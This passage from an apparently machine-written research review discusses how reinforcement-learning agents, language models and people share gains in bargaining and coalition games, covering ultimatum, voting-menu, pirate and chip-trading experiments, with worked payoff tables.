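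Early in training, proposers asked for up to 90 per cent of the saving, and their partners sometimes accepted. The partners then learned to refuse and wait for a chance to make their own proposal, so proposers began offering more. By the end, they offered roughly equal shares, and the companies reached agreement after an average of 1.03 rounds. In 1996, the economist Akira Okada had predicted that selfish players would share equally in this kind of game.

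For example, suppose the proposer needs both other companies, and each company expects a third of the payoff if bargaining starts again. After the 5 per cent loss, each partner can expect just under 32 out of 100 by refusing. The proposer must offer each of them that much and keeps just under 37, which is close to an equal split.

The result changes if the proposer needs only one of two interchangeable partners, as in the three-player majority game. It still has to offer just under 32, but it pays only one partner and keeps just over 68. Equal sharing among selfish players therefore depends on how easily they can replace one another. A language model that offered half in the majority game would be giving away much more than a selfish proposer has to, so its offer would be stronger evidence of its motives than an equal split among three companies that all need each other.

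Mak and colleagues also found that the agents' payoffs correlated strongly with their Shapley values (an R² of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect fit). One of the paper's examples shows how the two findings can both hold. Together, the three companies can save 0.88, while companies 1 and 2 can save 0.76 without company 3. The other pairs can save only 0.24 and 0.01. Companies 1 and 2 get 0.38 each if they split their saving equally, but only 0.29 each in an equal three-way split, so they do better to leave company 3 out.

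The Shapley values in this example are about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08. An equal split between companies 1 and 2 gives a broadly similar pattern of 0.38, 0.38 and 0. Agents that split equally and leave out companies that contribute little can therefore appear to pay each company according to its contribution. People in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment often did something similar.

Before these agents bargained, the experimenters trained parts of their networks to predict how much different coalitions would save. This training used calculated routes and no human bargaining, so it is unlikely to have taught them a norm of equal sharing. A related paper, *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is not evidence of whether agents learn to share equally, because its rules impose an equal split on every coalition and its agents could learn only whom to join.

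Two-player bargaining gives further evidence that rewards can be enough. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), pairs of simple learners played the ultimatum game repeatedly, taking turns as proposer. The proposer could offer a low share, half or a high share, and the responder chose one of the same three amounts as its minimum. Each learner kept a table of how well its choices had worked after each possible outcome of the previous round.

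The learners mostly settled on half when they changed their estimates slowly and gave a lot of weight to future rewards. Otherwise they usually settled on the low offer. They also chose half more often when the low offer was smaller, probably because a responder then has less to lose by holding out. Almost all the learners chose half when the low offer was 10 per cent, and about 80 per cent did when it was 25 per cent. At 45 per cent, the two choices were about equally common.

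Zheng and colleagues traced how this happened. A responder that had been accepting low offers would start to demand half. If the proposer raised its offer, both players kept earning rewards and the equal split became stable. Otherwise, the responder went back to accepting less. So learners can come to reject profitable but very unequal offers without emotions or training on text about fairness.

This weakens one possible sign of a human-text prior. A language model that rejects low offers from a repeat partner may be trying to get better offers later. Refusals in a single game with a stranger are harder to explain this way. The learners also had very few offers to choose from, with half as the only option between a low and a high offer, so the experiment cannot show that they would have found an exactly equal split among many possible divisions.

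*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a version in which learners play their neighbours on a grid. These learners reached fairer outcomes than players who copied successful neighbours. The review concludes that learning from rewards is enough to produce fairness. That is true of these games, but it does little to explain why people or language models are fair.

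### Messages, alliances and human conventions

Communication is one area where self-play learners differ from the people in the coalition experiments. In *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games*, Chen, Yang and Su (2022) trained agents on three-player weighted voting games and built their own version of the DeepMind agent for comparison. A proposer could attach a message of three symbols from an alphabet of five. The symbols had no fixed meaning, and the messages were not binding.

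In games between learners, small coalitions made up 65.75 per cent of agreements without messages and 89.5 per cent with them. The agents also agreed in fewer rounds when they could exchange messages. Chen and colleagues point out that a small coalition needs fewer acceptances and gives each member more on average, but makes it more likely that an agent will be left out.

Messages had the opposite effect on Shinoda and Funaki's students, who formed the grand coalition more often when they could chat. The two experiments are hard to compare directly, because a larger team in a voting game wins no more than a smaller one, whereas adding the third player often increased the payoff in the students' games. The students could also use a real language to make promises or appeal to fairness. Still, the contrast suggests a good test for language models, which is to have them play the same coalition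 game with and without chat and see whether chat makes them include more players, as it did the students, or leave more out.

Binding agreements also help self-play learners form teams. In Propose-Accept, nobody can take back an accepted deal. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* reports that learners trained independently failed to find beneficial alliances in simple models of economic competition. Success in weighted voting games therefore doesn't show that learners could build or keep an alliance that the rules did not enforce.

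Even when self-play learners find a stable way to play, it may not be how people play. The evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and usually need one another's help. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes agents trained without any human games on *no-press* Diplomacy, a version without conversation. They became better than people in a two-player version, but with seven players they developed a style very different from that of agents trained on human games.

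An agent trained on human games lost badly when the other six players came from self-play, and a self-play agent among six agents trained on human games did no better than average. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes a similar problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents trained only by self-play do poorly with human partners. A sound self-play method can find a strategy that is safe against any opponent in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but when players need to cooperate, a good strategy depends on what the others expect.

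Games with several stable conventions are therefore promising for testing whether language models have a prior learned from human text. If self-play learners settle on different conventions in different training runs, while language models repeatedly choose the one that people use, the rewards alone are a much less convincing explanation for the language models' choice.

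## Language models voting on three-party plans

Language models have also bargained in groups of three with binding votes, but they chose from a short list of plans and could not divide a prize as they liked. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali had one model play three representatives, each instructed to get the highest payoff for its own group. Every action came from a separate call to the model, so the only information it had about earlier moves was in the prompt.

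### A request, an offer and three votes

The main experiments used these rules:

1. One representative publicly asks for a plan by name. The request is not binding.
2. Another representative, the proposer, picks one plan from the menu. This is the only offer.
3. All three vote. If the offer gets enough votes, each group receives what the plan pays. Otherwise each group gets its fallback payoff.

Under unanimity the offer needs three yes votes, which makes every representative a veto player. Under majority rule it needs two.

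One of the games, played under unanimity, had this menu:

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

A fair-minded proposer would probably offer plan 1. The worst-off group gets 51 points, more than in any other plan, and every group gains at least 10 over the fallback. The proposer has to accept the smallest payoff of the three. (A proposer who cared only about equality would keep the fallback, which is the most even plan on the menu and also leaves everyone with little.)

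A shrewd proposer would offer plan 4. The proposer needs the requesting party's vote, and that party should accept anything above 42. Plan 4 gives the requesting party 47 and the proposer 57, the most the proposer can get with everyone's consent.

The model offered plan 2, as a short-sighted proposer would on seeing the 77. The requesting party voted no, and the proposer got 41, less than it would have got from either compromise.

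Plan 2 was probably a poor gamble for the proposer. It gives the proposer 77 points if the requesting party votes yes and 41 if it votes no, while plan 4 gives a fairly safe 57. Plan 2 has the higher expected score only if the chance of a yes vote is above 16/36, or 44 per cent. That is a lot to expect when a yes vote would lose the representative's own group nine points.

Under majority rule, shrewd and short-sighted proposers would both offer plan 2, because it passes by two votes to one. Only proposals made under the unanimity rule can show whether a proposer considered the votes or just picked the plan with its own highest payoff.

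### GPT-4.1 under two voting rules

In an earlier study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played under both rules, with eight plans on each menu. The proposer made an opening offer, the other two representatives made counteroffers, and the proposer then put a final offer to a vote. In six of the 18 games, everyone's interests were aligned, and the representatives passed the best plan every time. The other 12 were conflict games, in which exactly one plan would leave all three groups better off than the fallback.

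Ali ran the end of each game twice. In one version the proposer saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other it also saw their messages. This gave 24 results per rule in the conflict games:

| Rule | Passed at one group's expense | Passed with everyone gaining | Ended with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 2 | 22 |

The majority results look like ordinary selfish play. People also leave a player out when they need only one partner. But the nine failures are harder to explain as good strategy. Every menu had a plan that would benefit all three groups, so a proposer could always have offered something the others had reason to accept.

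Under unanimity, GPT-4.1 did badly. The proposer put the compromise to a final vote in only 2 of 24 cases, and it passed both times. The other representatives made 24 counteroffers in these games but never named the compromise.

Unanimity protected the weakest group. Averaged over all 18 games, the lowest of the three payoffs was about 5 points higher than under majority rule, on a scale of 0 to 100. Ali applied the three-vote threshold to the votes from the majority games and found that it would have blocked all 15 harmful deals, because someone had voted against each one. The higher payoffs therefore don't mean that the proposers became more considerate.

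Messages made no clear difference. Proposers who saw them conceded about 4 points less on average, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 12 points less to 1 point more. The students in Shinoda and Funaki's study became more inclusive when they could chat. GPT-4.1 showed no sign of this, although its representatives had much less chance to talk.

A follow-up suggests that GPT-4.1 so rarely compromised partly because it had trouble predicting votes. Ali asked for new final offers in the same bargaining histories, some of them with a "coalition aid". The aid counted how many groups would gain from each plan, repeated how many votes the offer needed, and told the proposer to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict histories under unanimity, proposers offered the compromise once with standard instructions and nine times with the aid. The aid made votes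 easier to predict but gave proposers no moral reason to compromise. Nobody voted on these offers.

The aid also made proposers about 32 percentage points more likely to choose the plan that was best for them among those that could pass, averaged over both voting rules. Under majority rule, that plan can leave a group worse off. So better foresight would make a selfish proposer more generous under unanimity but might well make it harsher under majority rule.

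### Showing the proposer how many groups gain

The coalition aid combined several kinds of help, so Ali designed a simpler game with four plans, like the example above, and gave it to Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Every game required unanimous agreement. The plan that paid the proposer most always hurt the requesting party. Two compromises left everyone better off, one paying the proposer more and the other paying the requesting party more.

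Two copies of the proposer received each game. In the first 60 games, one copy had only the standard instructions. The other also saw how many groups would gain from each plan and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 1 with the standard instructions to 37 with the additions.

The reminder alone might have caused some of that increase, so in 60 new games both copies received the reminder and only one received the counts. There were 6 beneficial agreements without the counts and 31 with them, a difference of 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59). In 26 games a beneficial plan passed only with the counts, and in one it passed only without them.

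The proposers in the second set of games made these offers:

| Plan offered | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff for the proposer, a loss for the requesting party | 54 | 29 |
| Compromise that pays the requesting party more | 4 | 17 |
| Compromise that pays the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 |

Without the counts, the proposer did much worse than chance. Half the plans on each menu benefited everyone, so a proposer who picked at random would offer one of them in about 30 of 60 games. If every game had the payoffs in the example, a random proposer would average 47.5 points and a shrewd one would earn 57. The actual proposer would average about 42, barely more than the fallback.

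The counts raised the proposers to roughly the level of chance. The proposers also split almost evenly between the two compromises, 17 to 14, as one would expect if they picked any plan marked with a 3. Ali makes the same point, and notes that one can't tell from the offers whether the model calculated how the others would vote. A shrewd proposer would have chosen the compromise in the third row every time, but only 16 of the 120 offers were for that plan.

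These results are evidence against a strong default to fair treatment in this setting. Qwen's proposer was shown the payoffs of all three groups and asked for a plan that would help everyone, but when it had no counts, it still offered the harmful plan 90 per cent of the time. These offers didn't serve its own interests either, since they earned it no more than the fallback.

The simplest explanation is that the model just named whichever plan paid its own group most. The requests fit this too. In all 60 games, the requesting party asked for the plan that paid it most. That plan always benefited everyone, but the choice need not reflect cooperation. On every menu, this party would lose from the proposer's favorite plan and gain from both compromises, so its highest payoff was always in one of the compromises.

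Both models date from 2025, and a stronger model may well work out the votes without help. The instruction to maximise could also have suppressed a tendency toward fairness, and neither experiment included a version without that instruction.

### Votes for unequal gains

Qwen's voters approved every offer that benefited everyone, 38 in the first set of games and 37 in the second. The requesting party vetoed every offer that would have lowered its score, 82 in the first set and 83 in the second, and the voters never saw these counts.

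This is less surprising than it looks because the model had already passed Ali's screening test of reading payoffs and voting, which a smaller Qwen model failed. The voters also saw an explicit comparison of their own payoffs under the offer and the fallback. In the example, the requesting party only had to recognize that 33 is less than 42.

The vetoes therefore don't show a preference for fairness, since a representative who rejects 33 points in favor of 42 is acting in its group's interest. The approvals are more informative because some of the gains were quite unequal. In the example, plan 4 would give the proposer 16 points more than the fallback and the requesting party only 5 more. Someone who resented the difference could reject the plan, giving up 5 points to deny the proposer 16.

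People do this in the ultimatum game, and some language models do too. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a University of Chicago research brief, describes a "human mode" in which a model makes fair offers and rejects low ones. The Qwen voters showed no similar behavior.

There are two reasons not to make much of this contrast. First, the voters may not have known how unequal the gains were. Ali says they saw the request, the offer and their own payoffs, and a voter that doesn't know what the others will get can't compare its gain with theirs. Second, people don't always punish inequality in group votes. Agranov and colleagues showed this in a one-round game that also had a single final offer. People playing Ali's games might have voted much as Qwen did, but the experiments had no human participants.

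### Ten pirates and 100 coins

The fixed menus also usually prevented proposers from dividing the gains equally. In the example, even the most generous plan gives the three groups gains of 10, 16 and 18 points. A more direct test would let language models divide a prize, preferably with players of unequal weight.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with weighted votes. This includes apex games such as the 2-1-1-1 game, in which one large player can win with any small one, and David Baron and John Ferejohn's standard model of majority-rule bargaining, in which a randomly chosen proposer divides the prize. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, note that coalition bargaining has no widely used benchmark. Their benchmark is for a different kind of negotiation, and they tested it on planning and reinforcement-learning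 methods, not language models.

Language models have divided a prize by majority vote in a simpler game with equal votes. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), Huang, Li and colleagues had ten copies of one model play out a well-known puzzle about pirates. The most senior pirate proposes how to divide 100 gold coins, and everyone votes, including the proposer. If at least half accept, the game ends. Otherwise the pirates throw the proposer overboard and the next in rank makes a proposal. In the prompt, each pirate's first goal is to survive and its second is to get as many coins as possible. A pirate may also like to see another go overboard, if that harms neither goal.

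The selfish solution comes from working backward. With two pirates left, the senior one's own vote is enough, so it keeps everything. With three left, the proposer needs one more vote and can buy it for one coin from the last pirate, who would otherwise get nothing. Each earlier proposer likewise buys the cheapest votes available. With ten pirates, the first keeps 96 coins and gives one each to the third, fifth, seventh and ninth.

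Huang and colleagues print one complete game between copies of GPT-3.5:

| Proposer | Coins kept | Coins given away | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate 1 | 100 | None | 1 of 10 | Overboard |
| Pirate 2 | 99 | 1 to pirate 4 | 4 of 9 | Overboard |
| Pirate 3 | 50 | 1 each to pirates 4 to 9, and 44 to pirate 10 | 8 of 8 | Accepted |

No proposer offered anything close to an equal split. The first two made the same mistake as Qwen's, asking for so much that the vote failed. The third kept half, but this is weak evidence of a fairness norm, because it gave 44 coins to one pirate whose vote it could have bought for far fewer. The other six voters accepted one coin each. In the selfish solution, three of those six should have refused, because pirate 4 would have kept 97 coins as the next proposer, and pirates 6 and 8 would have received the same single coin from it. This is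 a single game with a very old model, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how language models behave in general.

The study gives scores for 13 models but no average divisions. The scores are still enough to calculate the least that some models' proposers kept. Half of the score depends on how close the proposals are to the selfish solution, and the other half on how often the voters follow it. If the first pirate offered everyone 10 coins and all accepted, the votes would be perfect but the proposal would be far off, and the total score would be 57 out of 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 87.9 over five games. Even if its voters made no mistakes, its proposals can have misplaced at most about 24 coins on average, so the proposers must have kept an average of at least 72. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 65 coins for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen-2-72B.

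Those five models clearly did not usually split payoffs equally. Lower scores are ambiguous. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 57.4, almost exactly what immediate equal splits would earn, but selfish proposals and poor voting could produce the same score.

The pirate game also has problems as a test of fairness:

- The solution is famous. A model that keeps 96 coins may be repeating an answer from its training text, in which case human writing taught it the selfish division. GPT-3.5 did cope with different numbers of coins, which makes pure repetition less likely for that model.
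- A failed proposal kills the proposer. A generous offer may come from caution.
- The prompt covers what happens if a majority accepts or a majority rejects, but it leaves a tie unclear. The 96-coin solution depends on a 5–5 tie being enough.
- Wording matters a great deal. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored between 54 and 88.

Divide the Dollar, another game in the same study, involves no vote and no choice of partner. Ten players each name an amount. If the amounts add up to no more than 100, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. GPT-3.5's players began by asking for close to 10 each, then asked for more after a success and less after a failure. Any set of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, because a player who asked for more would ruin the deal and one who asked for less would get fewer coins, but Huang and colleagues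 treat 10 each as the equilibrium.

The scoring has the same gap, since it measures only how close the total is to 100. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 98.1 therefore shows good coordination but does not show whether the shares were equal. In a more informative variation, the experimenters made one player demand 91 in every round, and the other players lowered their demands. If GPT-3.5 had a tendency to settle on 10 each, it did not hold when another player insisted on more. A two-player version in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) has the same weakness as the ultimatum game, since half is the obvious choice.

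### Majorities without a prize to divide

In some studies, language models form majorities or reach group agreements, but the payoff is not a prize to split. The most suggestive is *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), which simulates an economy. Copies of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model play workers who decide how much to work. In one version, they hold an election every tax year to choose who sets the tax rates, and each candidate publishes its reasoning and a tax plan before the vote.

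In a simulation run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. The third was about 25 per cent worse off on the study's measure of well-being, which depends on income after tax, hours worked and satisfaction with the taxes. Karten and colleagues describe this as a tyranny of the majority that arose without any rule requiring it. The pair resembles those that people form when two can do well without the third, but it lasted over repeated elections, unlike the pairs in most laboratory games. This was only one run, and the simulation gives workers different skills and personas, which could account for some of the gap in well-being. In another run, with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year.

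In related work, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated a well-known test in which six parties negotiate over a building project. A deal is acceptable if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including two with a veto, so the group can leave one party out. By default, the prompts tell the parties to cooperate and prioritize a deal.

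The software calculates from the scores whether a deal is acceptable, and no party casts a binding vote, so a party cannot reject a deal that meets its minimum but treats it unfairly. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added measures of how evenly the benefits are split because the original success rate could hide cooperation that came at one party's expense.

In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), models represent political parties and negotiate the text of a coalition agreement, but they have no money or ministries to divide. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies which groups of models are stable, assuming that each model cares only about who else is in its group. That assumption rules out bargaining over shares, so the paper cannot address what the large player in the 2-1-1-1 game should offer a small one.

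## Humans, language models and statistical agents in three-player trading

Ali's voting games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have bargained any better than the models. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents play the same game, in which three players trade coloured chips. The game is a weak test of coalition forming, because two players cannot exclude the third, but it allows a fairly direct comparison of how people and models bargain.

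### Chips with private values

Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, the software randomly picks each player's private value per chip, between 10 cents and $1. The 2-chip version has green and red chips, the 3-chip version adds blue, and the 4-chip version adds purple. Extra colours make good trades harder to find. In the 2-chip version, a proposer starts with an average of about 37 trades that would earn them money and that another player might accept. The average is about 121 in the 3-chip version and 251 in the 4-chip version.

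The game lasts nine turns, and each player proposes on three of them. The proposer offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two players accept or decline privately and at the same time. If both accept, the trade goes to one of them at random. Players can see all holdings and past trades, but not each other's values. They cannot chat.

Suppose Ana values a red chip at 90 cents and Ben values it at 30 cents. Ana asks for five red chips and offers green ones in return. Ben's five red chips are worth $1.50 to him and $4.50 to her, so the trade creates a surplus of $3. The number of green chips only determines how they share it:

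| Green chips Ana gives for five red | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 6 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 8 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Swapping five chips for five gives Ana twice as much of the surplus as Ben, although the trade looks even. Splitting the surplus equally takes six green chips, but Ana can't work that out because she doesn't know Ben's value. Players in this game therefore can't deliberately aim for equal gains, though they can follow a custom of one-for-one swaps.

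The total is $3 in every row. The study mainly measures performance by the whole group's surplus, which is the same whether the players are generous or stingy, as long as the same chips change hands.

### People, models and Bayesian agents

The human players were 216 people in the United States, recruited online. Each version had 24 groups of three, and each group played two games, for a total of 144 games. Participants received $4 plus their gains from trading, and earned $12.24 on average.

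Qian and colleagues then repeated each game from the same starting position with groups of language models, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old. Each model played once with simple instructions adapted from those given to the human players and once in a "refined" version, which drafted three trades and chose one.

The Bayesian agents are programs written for this game that assign a probability to each value the other players might place on the chips. An agent proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the chance that someone will accept. It has no representation of fairness and assumes that the others accept any trade that leaves them better off. It also learns from their answers. For example, if Ben refuses five green chips for five red ones, the agent infers that a red chip is worth at least 50 cents to him.

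The table shows each group's average surplus as a percentage of the best possible total. A computer can calculate that total from everyone's private values, but players who bargain without knowing each other's values are unlikely to reach it.

| Players | 2-chip | 3-chip | 4-chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

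The refined models scored within 4 points of the simple ones. GPT-4o's totals did not differ significantly from people's in any version, but Gemini's were significantly lower in the 3-chip and 4-chip games. The claim that language models match people therefore depends on GPT-4o alone. The 2-chip game adds little support for that claim, because the human average there is so uncertain that even the Bayesian agents' 14-point lead is not significant.

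### Different offers behind similar totals

The offers themselves were quite different. These are the medians for the 3-chip game:

| Players | Proposer's gain from accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, accepted offers | Chips given per chip requested, rejected offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | $0.20 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.40 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
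| Bayesian agents | $3.20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In a typical accepted trade, a GPT-4o proposer gave eight chips for five, as in the last row of Ana's table, and gained only 20 cents. Groups of GPT-4o players still did as well as groups of people, so much of the surplus must have gone to the players who accepted. The players in each group were copies of the same model and took turns proposing, so one who overpaid on one turn could benefit from another's overpayment on the next. In a group with people or Bayesian agents, GPT-4o would probably have lost money to them.

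Qian and colleagues do not give overall acceptance rates, but they write in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that other models usually accepted the models' offers, while people's offers were more likely to be refused. The Bayesian agents refused most often. They could bargain hard because a refusal uses up only one turn out of nine, whereas in the ultimatum game it forfeits the whole prize. They also learned something about the other players' values from a refusal.

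The study also checks whether each action looked wise in hindsight. In one game, a player accepted a trade on the first turn that brought their holdings to $10.80, but it used up chips they needed for a second-turn offer that would have brought them to $11.00. The language models made this kind of mistake more often than the other players, which suggests poor planning, though the differences were modest.

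### How much did people care about fairness?

In the survey after the game, participants described their strategies, and Qian and colleagues counted 112 answers about profit, 56 about collaboration and 55 about collecting particular colours. Participants rated themselves between 5.3 and 5.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (highly competitive) to 10 (highly collaborative). Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one swaps as a fairness norm and write that participants consistently emphasised fairness and cooperation in the survey. Their count of the answers gives a different impression, although some participants clearly did care about the others' gains.

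One-for-one offers can also be nearly as profitable as the best selfish offer. Suppose Ana proposes first, wants ten red chips, and knows only that the other two players each value a red chip at between 10 cents and $1, with every value equally likely. If she offers ten green chips, each player will accept if they value a red chip at less than 50 cents. The chance that at least one accepts is 69 per cent, and Ana would then gain $4, for an average gain of $2.77. Offering nine green chips would raise her gain to $4.50 but lower the chance to 63 per cent, for an average of $2.82. That is her best offer, and an even swap earns her only 5 cents less on average.

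An even swap costs more for a player with less to gain. If Ana valued red chips at 70 cents, she would do best to offer seven green chips, and an even swap would cost her about a sixth of her expected gain. The medians can't show whether people follow a norm, which would require checking whether they still make one-for-one offers when their own values make such offers expensive.

### Why the models gave so much away

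GPT-4o and Gemini gave away more than people did, but this is not good evidence that they were kinder. Their instructions were to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss. In the 2-chip game, Gemini's proposers still lost an average of 31 cents on accepted offers.

A difference in the set-up may explain much of this. Before people sent an offer, the screen showed them what their chips would be worth if someone accepted it, but the models had to calculate this themselves. When the models responded to an offer, the prompt gave their exact gain or loss. A model that multiplies badly but accepts any offer that benefits it would make overgenerous offers and refuse few, whatever its attitude to the other players. Ali's Qwen model similarly chose proposals poorly but voted reliably for its own gains.

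Qian and colleagues suggest other causes, including training that rewards agreeable conversation and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. Their experiment cannot separate these from simple errors. Evidence from other negotiations makes weak bargaining a plausible part of the explanation:

- Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could work out what the other side wanted, but often made concessions without getting something valuable in return.
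- In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers run by several small OpenAI models often revealed the lowest price they would take, against their instructions.
- Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, tested models including GPT-5 in a trading game with several players. The models followed the rules well, but sometimes priced a resource above the value that the rules gave it.

### Human outcomes without human reasons

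GPT-4o matched people's total earnings but made very different offers. Two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-o4-mini, asked for one chip in return for one chip in about 90 per cent of their offers, which would earn them next to nothing. Their ratios of chips requested to chips given were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, but their groups earned much less than people's did.

Qian and colleagues attribute the small models' swaps to caution and "lazy generation", and people's swaps to fairness. Both explanations could be right, since people's trades were profitable enough to have taken some thought. But the ratio alone supports neither, just as an offer of half in the ultimatum game doesn't show why someone made it.

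Matching human outcomes is therefore much easier than matching human reasons, and better data on the same offers would not show whether the reasons match. To find out, the experimenter has to change the game so that different reasons lead to different choices. Showing Ana that Ben values red chips at 30 cents would be enough here. She will then offer six green chips for his five red ones if she wants equal gains, five if she follows the one-for-one custom, and four if she only wants to maximise her own gain.

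Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, did reveal such values to newer models, but in games with only two bargainers. In one game, a buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about a price, and each was told to maximise its own gains. When each knew exactly what the item was worth to the other, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 split the gains evenly. With the same information, copies of Grok 4.7 averaged 0.17 on a scale where an even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0, compared with 0.71 when they knew only that a profitable deal was possible.

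The player who sent the last message could only accept or reject, so a selfish player making the final offer could have demanded nearly everything. Claude's even splits are therefore better evidence of a fairness norm than anything in the chip game, although an even split is also the obvious compromise. Grok bargained differently, which is a reason to be careful with general claims about how language models bargain.

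### Missing features of a coalition game

The chip game leaves out most of what makes coalition bargaining distinctive. Players cannot form a binding team or agree to trade only with each other. They also cannot choose a partner, because if both other players accept an offer, one of them is picked at random. A player who misses out on a trade keeps all their chips and can propose a new one soon afterwards. One could give the game a characteristic function by calculating what each pair would earn by trading only with each other, but the rules give a pair no way to use this as a threat.

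In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) gave groups of three 12 points to divide. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. All 2,234 participants were human, but the software presented some of them to the others as AI. In groups with both labels, the players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less per round than those labelled human. They were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for the players labelled human. This difference accounted for 29 per cent of the gap in earnings, and smaller payoffs within agreements accounted for the rest.

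The chip game cannot distinguish between exclusion and poor terms in this way. The result also matters for any experiment that puts people and models in the same group, because knowing that a player is a model may be enough to change how people treat it.

*Choose Your Agent*, a follow-up by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), partly mixes the three kinds of player, which Qian and colleagues never did. On each turn, 243 people in groups of three could play for themselves or get help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other players could not tell which they had chosen. With a better prompt than in the earlier study, groups made up only of this model reached 59.5 per cent of the best possible surplus, compared with 53.7 per cent for people, so the weak trading of the small models was not a fixed trait.

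In one condition, the model suggested an offer that the player could edit. Players sent 71 per cent of these offers unchanged. When they edited an offer, they made the trade smaller in 49 per cent of cases and larger in 37 per cent. Zhu and colleagues argue that people were adjusting the offers to fit social norms. But the average change was only about half a chip, and the model's delay used up more than 10 of the 60 seconds that players had for a proposal, so caution or haste could explain the edits equally well.

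## Coalition experiments that supply the sharing rule

Players in the chip game set their own terms but could not form a coalition. Two other studies report stable coalitions and fair shares among language models that form groups or divide a joint reward, but the experimenters supplied the sharing rule. In one study they fixed the split in advance, and in the other they taught the agents how to work it out.

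### Groups with equal shares built in

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu treat coalition formation as a hedonic game, in which players care only about who is in their group. An ordinary coalition game becomes hedonic once the rules fix how each group splits its payoff. If the 2-1-1-1 game required equal shares, for example, players could still choose whom to join, but the large player could no longer hold out for more than half.

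The study measures success by Nash stability. A grouping is Nash-stable if no single player would prefer to join another existing group or work alone. A player can join a group without its members' consent.

Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a coordination cost that rises with its size:

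$$v(S) = \text{average of the best scores in } S - 0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

Each member's payoff is v(S)/|S|, so equal division is part of the definition of the game.

The paper illustrates this with three agents, whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). The best scores of agents 1 and 2 together are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.58. Subtracting a coordination cost of 0.37 leaves 0.21, or 0.10 each. All three agents together earn only 0.07, or 0.02 each. Guo, Wu and Yiu use these two groups to show that a larger team can have better skills and still pay its members less. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

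| Group | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Value | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

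Every agent does best alone. Bargaining over shares wouldn't change this, because each pair earns less in total than either of its members would earn alone.

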